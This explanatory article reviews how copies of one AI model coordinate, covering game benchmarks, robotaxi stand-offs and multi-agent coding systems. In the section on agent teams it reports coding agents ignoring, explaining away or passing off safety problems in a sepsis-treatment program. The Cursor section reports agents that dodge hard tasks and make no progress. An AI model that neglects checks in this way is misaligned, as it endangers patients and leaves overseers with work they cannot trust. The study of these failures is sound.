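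### Do more capable models do better?

Newer models gave mixed results in Cat & Dog. Hayler and colleagues varied how much reasoning each model could do before choosing. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall only 11% of the time even at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.2 to 0.9, apparently because the model more often concluded that a shared convention existed.

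These percentages are hard to interpret for copies, because a model that prefers the light could still do well with its own copy if it used the light consistently, as Gemini 3 Pro did. The test of newer models measured how often they sent a signal, but not whether another instance would have understood it.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger coordination with a different method. Each model wrote a program to play a game, tested it with a partner program from the same run, and revised it as often as its budget allowed. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs that had never played together. The games included Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen, and Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory.

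In one kitchen where partners have to work out a convention while playing, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with the partners they had trained with and 218 with partners from other runs. Claude Opus 5's programs dropped further, from 209 to 120. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 23 with partners from other runs.

Scores improved more clearly with model capability in the simplest version of Yokai. When programs from different runs were paired, those by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.7 and those by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. Both models used the same kind of setup, so better testing tools alone can't explain the gap between them. Better tools could explain part of the improvement since Hayler and colleagues' study, in which models wrote each program in one attempt.

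The tasks also make it easier to settle roles than an empty message log does. Over a long game, each program can watch what the other does and adapt, and a brief clash does little harm. In Overcooked V2, the two cooks also have separate programs from the start, so the model can build different roles into them. All players share the score, so no program gains by refusing to give way. The results suggest that current models can write good rules for settling roles when they have time to test them. It is still unknown whether two running instances would settle who posts first on a single occasion.

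### Jobs that every copy leaves to the others

Copies can also leave a job undone when each has its own task and none is responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running the same model. In each team, a manager divided a programming project among eight coders.

One project was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because the 100-patient test set had 28 patients with sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

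Teams accepted many more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task in the study.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program would harm patients. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

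This resembles the problem in which several copies wait for one of them to run a test. Each coder can reasonably stick to its own part, but if they all do, nobody checks the whole. It isn't a war of attrition, though, because the agents shared a goal and weren't deliberately holding out.

Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but didn't close it. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, although the results were uneven for two of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable fix and brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

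The coders who shared responsibility were also told to fix any safety problem they saw, wherever it came from, so responsibility and permission to act can't fully explain why naming a lead worked better. The difference may be that the lead held the job alone. When eight copies had the same instruction, each could still assume that another would do the checking.

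## Waiting and stand-offs in deployed systems

Robotaxis are the most visible example of copies of one program meeting outside experiments. When two cars from the same fleet meet in a narrow street, they normally run the same driving software. The payoffs differ a little from those in the message log case, because the car that goes first gets through sooner and so does slightly better than the one that waits. But if both go, they may crash, and sufficiently cautious software will make both wait.

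### Robotaxis that meet face to face

In July 2024 Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, posted a video of two cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, failing to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues, who include Foerster, cite it as a real-world example of the tie-breaking problem in their narrow tunnel task. They don't say how the encounter ended, so it could have been a deadlock or just a delay.

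Some of these encounters end without help. A 21-second video from Miami Beach shows two Waymos stopped at an intersection while traffic builds up behind one of them. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* reports that one of the cars then turned right, but doesn't explain why that car went first. In February 2023, two Waymos in San Francisco stopped facing each other and then drove past each other, according to a photo caption in Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024). Small differences in position or sensor readings could have determined which car moved first in both cases, but neither report mentions any.

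People had to end a better-documented stand-off on December 6, 2025. Two empty Waymos touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn on a dead-end street in San Francisco. Both stopped, blocking a third Waymo coming down the road. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, quotes the company as saying that its roadside team drove the vehicles back to the depot manually. The failure began when both cars moved into the same space at the same time. The widely shared video shows only the aftermath, and the cars may have stopped because they touched, not because each was waiting for the other to go.

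Zhou also describes a video from November 2024 that looks more like the narrow tunnel. Two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van, and a third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction. A fourth behind it would have made it harder for that side to back up. Zhou doesn't say how the cars got out. In Austin, two Cruise robotaxis ended up face to face during a traffic jam. The Drive reports that a witness saw Cruise workers trying to move cars by remote control, but the cause of the jam remained unknown.

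None of these reports identifies a rule for who should go first. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that each car acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when cars face each other. His explanation is plausible, but only the cars' records could show what each was waiting for.

### Waiting for the same thing

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* that cars from one company can get stuck because identical strategies prevent them from taking different roles. They are right about exact copies in a symmetric position, but the two news reports they cite are poor examples of this.

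The first concerns Cruise cars that blocked an intersection in Houston. The traffic lights there were stuck on red in every direction after a storm, although Qi and colleagues describe the intersection as having no signals. A witness quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Self driving cars in Houston stop, block intersection after thunderstorm* said that three cars were waiting for the lights to turn green. Cruise told KHOU that its vehicles stop completely when they encounter an obstacle or unusual situation. The cars were delayed but eventually found a way through. Any one of them would probably have stopped even if it had been alone.

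Their other example is a Waymo parking lot in San Francisco, where cars honked at each other at night in the summer of 2024. InsideEVs reported that the cars seemed to neighbors to be getting in each other's way as they parked, but that doesn't establish a deadlock. Waymo told CBS News that it had recently made its cars honk when another car reversed too close to them. This worked well in the city, but the company hadn't expected it to happen so often in its own lots, where the reversing car was usually another Waymo. The company changed the software, but NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that the noise continued after at least two updates.

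*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. The van had apparently been blocking a lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. This was a queue rather than a stand-off, because no car was waiting for another to choose. But at least one of 23 human drivers would probably have been willing to cross the double line.

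Copies can also overload the people who are supposed to help them. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before going. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo as saying that the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, which delayed some responses. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and Waymo suspended its service until Sunday afternoon.

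This kind of delay matters for any design in which a person settles the question if the copies don't. This fallback may work well for one pair, but when many copies have the same doubt at once, they will all ask for help together.

### Letting the cars settle it as they drive

Qi and colleagues propose a method for two cars to break a tie without messages or fixed priorities. Each car keeps a number, called its opinion, that is positive if the car leans toward going first and negative if it leans toward yielding. Each car estimates the other's opinion from the other car's movement and shifts its own in the opposite direction. The undecided state is unstable, so a small difference between the two opinions grows until one car goes and the other yields.

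In one simulation study, two cars met in a narrow corridor with one side lane, and one had to pull over. Each pairing of rules was run 100 times.

| Rules the two cars follow | Success |
|---|---|
| The same fixed plan for which car yields | 100% |
| Opposite fixed plans | 0% |
| A fixed plan against "the closer car goes first" | 48–65% |
| Both follow "the closer car goes first" | 76% |
| The opinion method against any of these rules, or itself | 100% |

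Two cars that shared the rule "the closer car goes first" still failed in about a quarter of runs. The failures happened when the cars were about equally close, because noise and delay could give them different results for which was closer. Two instances that compare their remaining budgets could fail in the same way if they read the budgets at different moments.

The opinion method still needs some difference between the cars, as Angluin's result about identical processors implies. In the simulation, each car using the method had its own random bias. The guarantee also covers only two agents choosing between two options.

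In another simulation, two robot arms had to move objects across a shared table. When one arm always had priority, the pair succeeded in only 11 of 20 trials, partly because the other arm kept waiting if the arm with priority was delayed. With the opinion method, the pair succeeded in all 20. No robotaxi company has reported using the method on the road.

### What traffic records can't show

People often film robotaxis that get stuck, but rarely ones that pass each other smoothly. Waymo was giving 450,000 paid rides a week by December 2025, according to Zhou, so its cars presumably meet often without trouble. There seems to be no public count of how often they meet, so it is impossible to calculate what share of meetings fail.

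Official figures don't show how often self-driving cars get stuck waiting for each other. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Austin has logged 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023, but the total mixes blocked traffic with collisions, near misses and other problems. Federal data list more than 1,400 crashes that Waymo reported between July 2021 and November 2025, but Zhou notes that the data don't separate crashes with human-driven cars from those with other self-driving cars. Even a complete crash database would leave out cars that wait for each other without colliding. In release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) mentions one collision report involving two of its vehicles, but one of them was parked.

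The power failure is a partial exception, because Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. But in its statement, the company didn't say how many attempts failed or how often two Waymos arrived together.

### Coding agents waiting for a lock

Companies that run many coding agents have published more about the rules their agents follow. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, published Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. It describes how the company tried to get many agents to work on one project. At first all the agents had equal status. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. The file had a lock, so the first agent to get the lock chose its task first.

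The agents often held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have, and spent most of their time waiting. Some work continued, so this was mainly a delay, but if an agent failed while holding the lock, the others could have waited forever unless something released it. Some agents also tried to acquire a lock they already held, which under many locking systems leaves a program waiting for itself.

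The agents waited because the lock forced them to, and they don't seem to have been holding out for a better role. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up by Lin, reports that Cursor gave them a tool for waiting on another agent's work and they rarely used it. Encouraging them to act sooner would therefore have helped little.

Cursor then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file, but an agent's update would fail if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The first agent to write therefore succeeded, and the others had to deal with the new version. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. Work continued for long periods without progress.

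This delay resembles the volunteer's dilemma, because the whole project benefits when one agent takes on a hard task. But Lin doesn't say whether the agents expected others to take the hard tasks. They may simply have preferred safe changes, as a single agent might.

Cursor solved most of these problems by assigning roles. Planners created tasks, and workers completed them without coordinating with other workers. In the final version, one planner was responsible for the whole project and could hand parts of it to subplanners. The system reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

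A mechanism meant to coordinate agents can itself make them wait. One of Cursor's earlier designs could go only as fast as its slowest worker. Cursor also tried having an integrator check and combine everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to go through it. In another version, one agent had to plan, supervise, review and write code, and it sometimes went to sleep at random or stopped launching other agents.

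The agents also acted at the same time when waiting would have been better. When Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, one small error could halt the whole system. Many agents then tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Cursor ended this by tolerating a small, steady number of errors, so that agents could leave a problem for another agent. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, problems left to others often went unfixed. Lin credits the difference in Cursor's system to clear ownership, since every part of the project had an agent responsible for it.

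### Sixteen copies and one bug

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early 2026 Anthropic project that came closer to using exact copies. Sixteen instances of Claude worked together on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They started from the same prompt, with no memory of earlier sessions except what was in the project's files, and no agent coordinated them.

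To claim a task, an instance wrote a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two instances tried to claim the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. Such clashes were likely because the instances usually picked the next most obvious problem, but they caused little delay because the second instance could start on another task instead of waiting for the first to release its claim.

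This worked well while there were many separate problems to fix. It broke down when the instances tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one giant task. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 of them didn't help. The instances were acting simultaneously, and the claim files couldn't prevent this because there was only one task to claim.

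Carlini solved the problem by writing a new test. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, further tests could narrow down the cause. Because the files were chosen at random, the instances could work on different bugs in different files.

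Carlini used a similar method to save time on other tests. Each instance could run a random 1% or 10% of them. Its sample stayed the same between runs, so it could tell when it had broken something, and the samples differed between instances, so the group still covered all the files. Two copies with the same prompt would also see different failures, which gives them a reason to start on different tasks.

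Lin and Carlini both describe systems they built themselves, and neither reports a controlled comparison of the designs before and after each fix. Cursor also changed its models and instructions over the same period, so the planners may not account for all of the improvement. It now uses different models for different roles, so not all of its agents are copies of the same model.

The reasons for waiting are also largely missing. Cursor logged every agent message and action with a timestamp, but Lin doesn't report how often agents waited for each other or for how long. The Git history of Carlini's project shows instances claiming tasks. Researchers could use it to measure how long each claim lasted, but not to determine whether an instance had held back to see what the others would choose.
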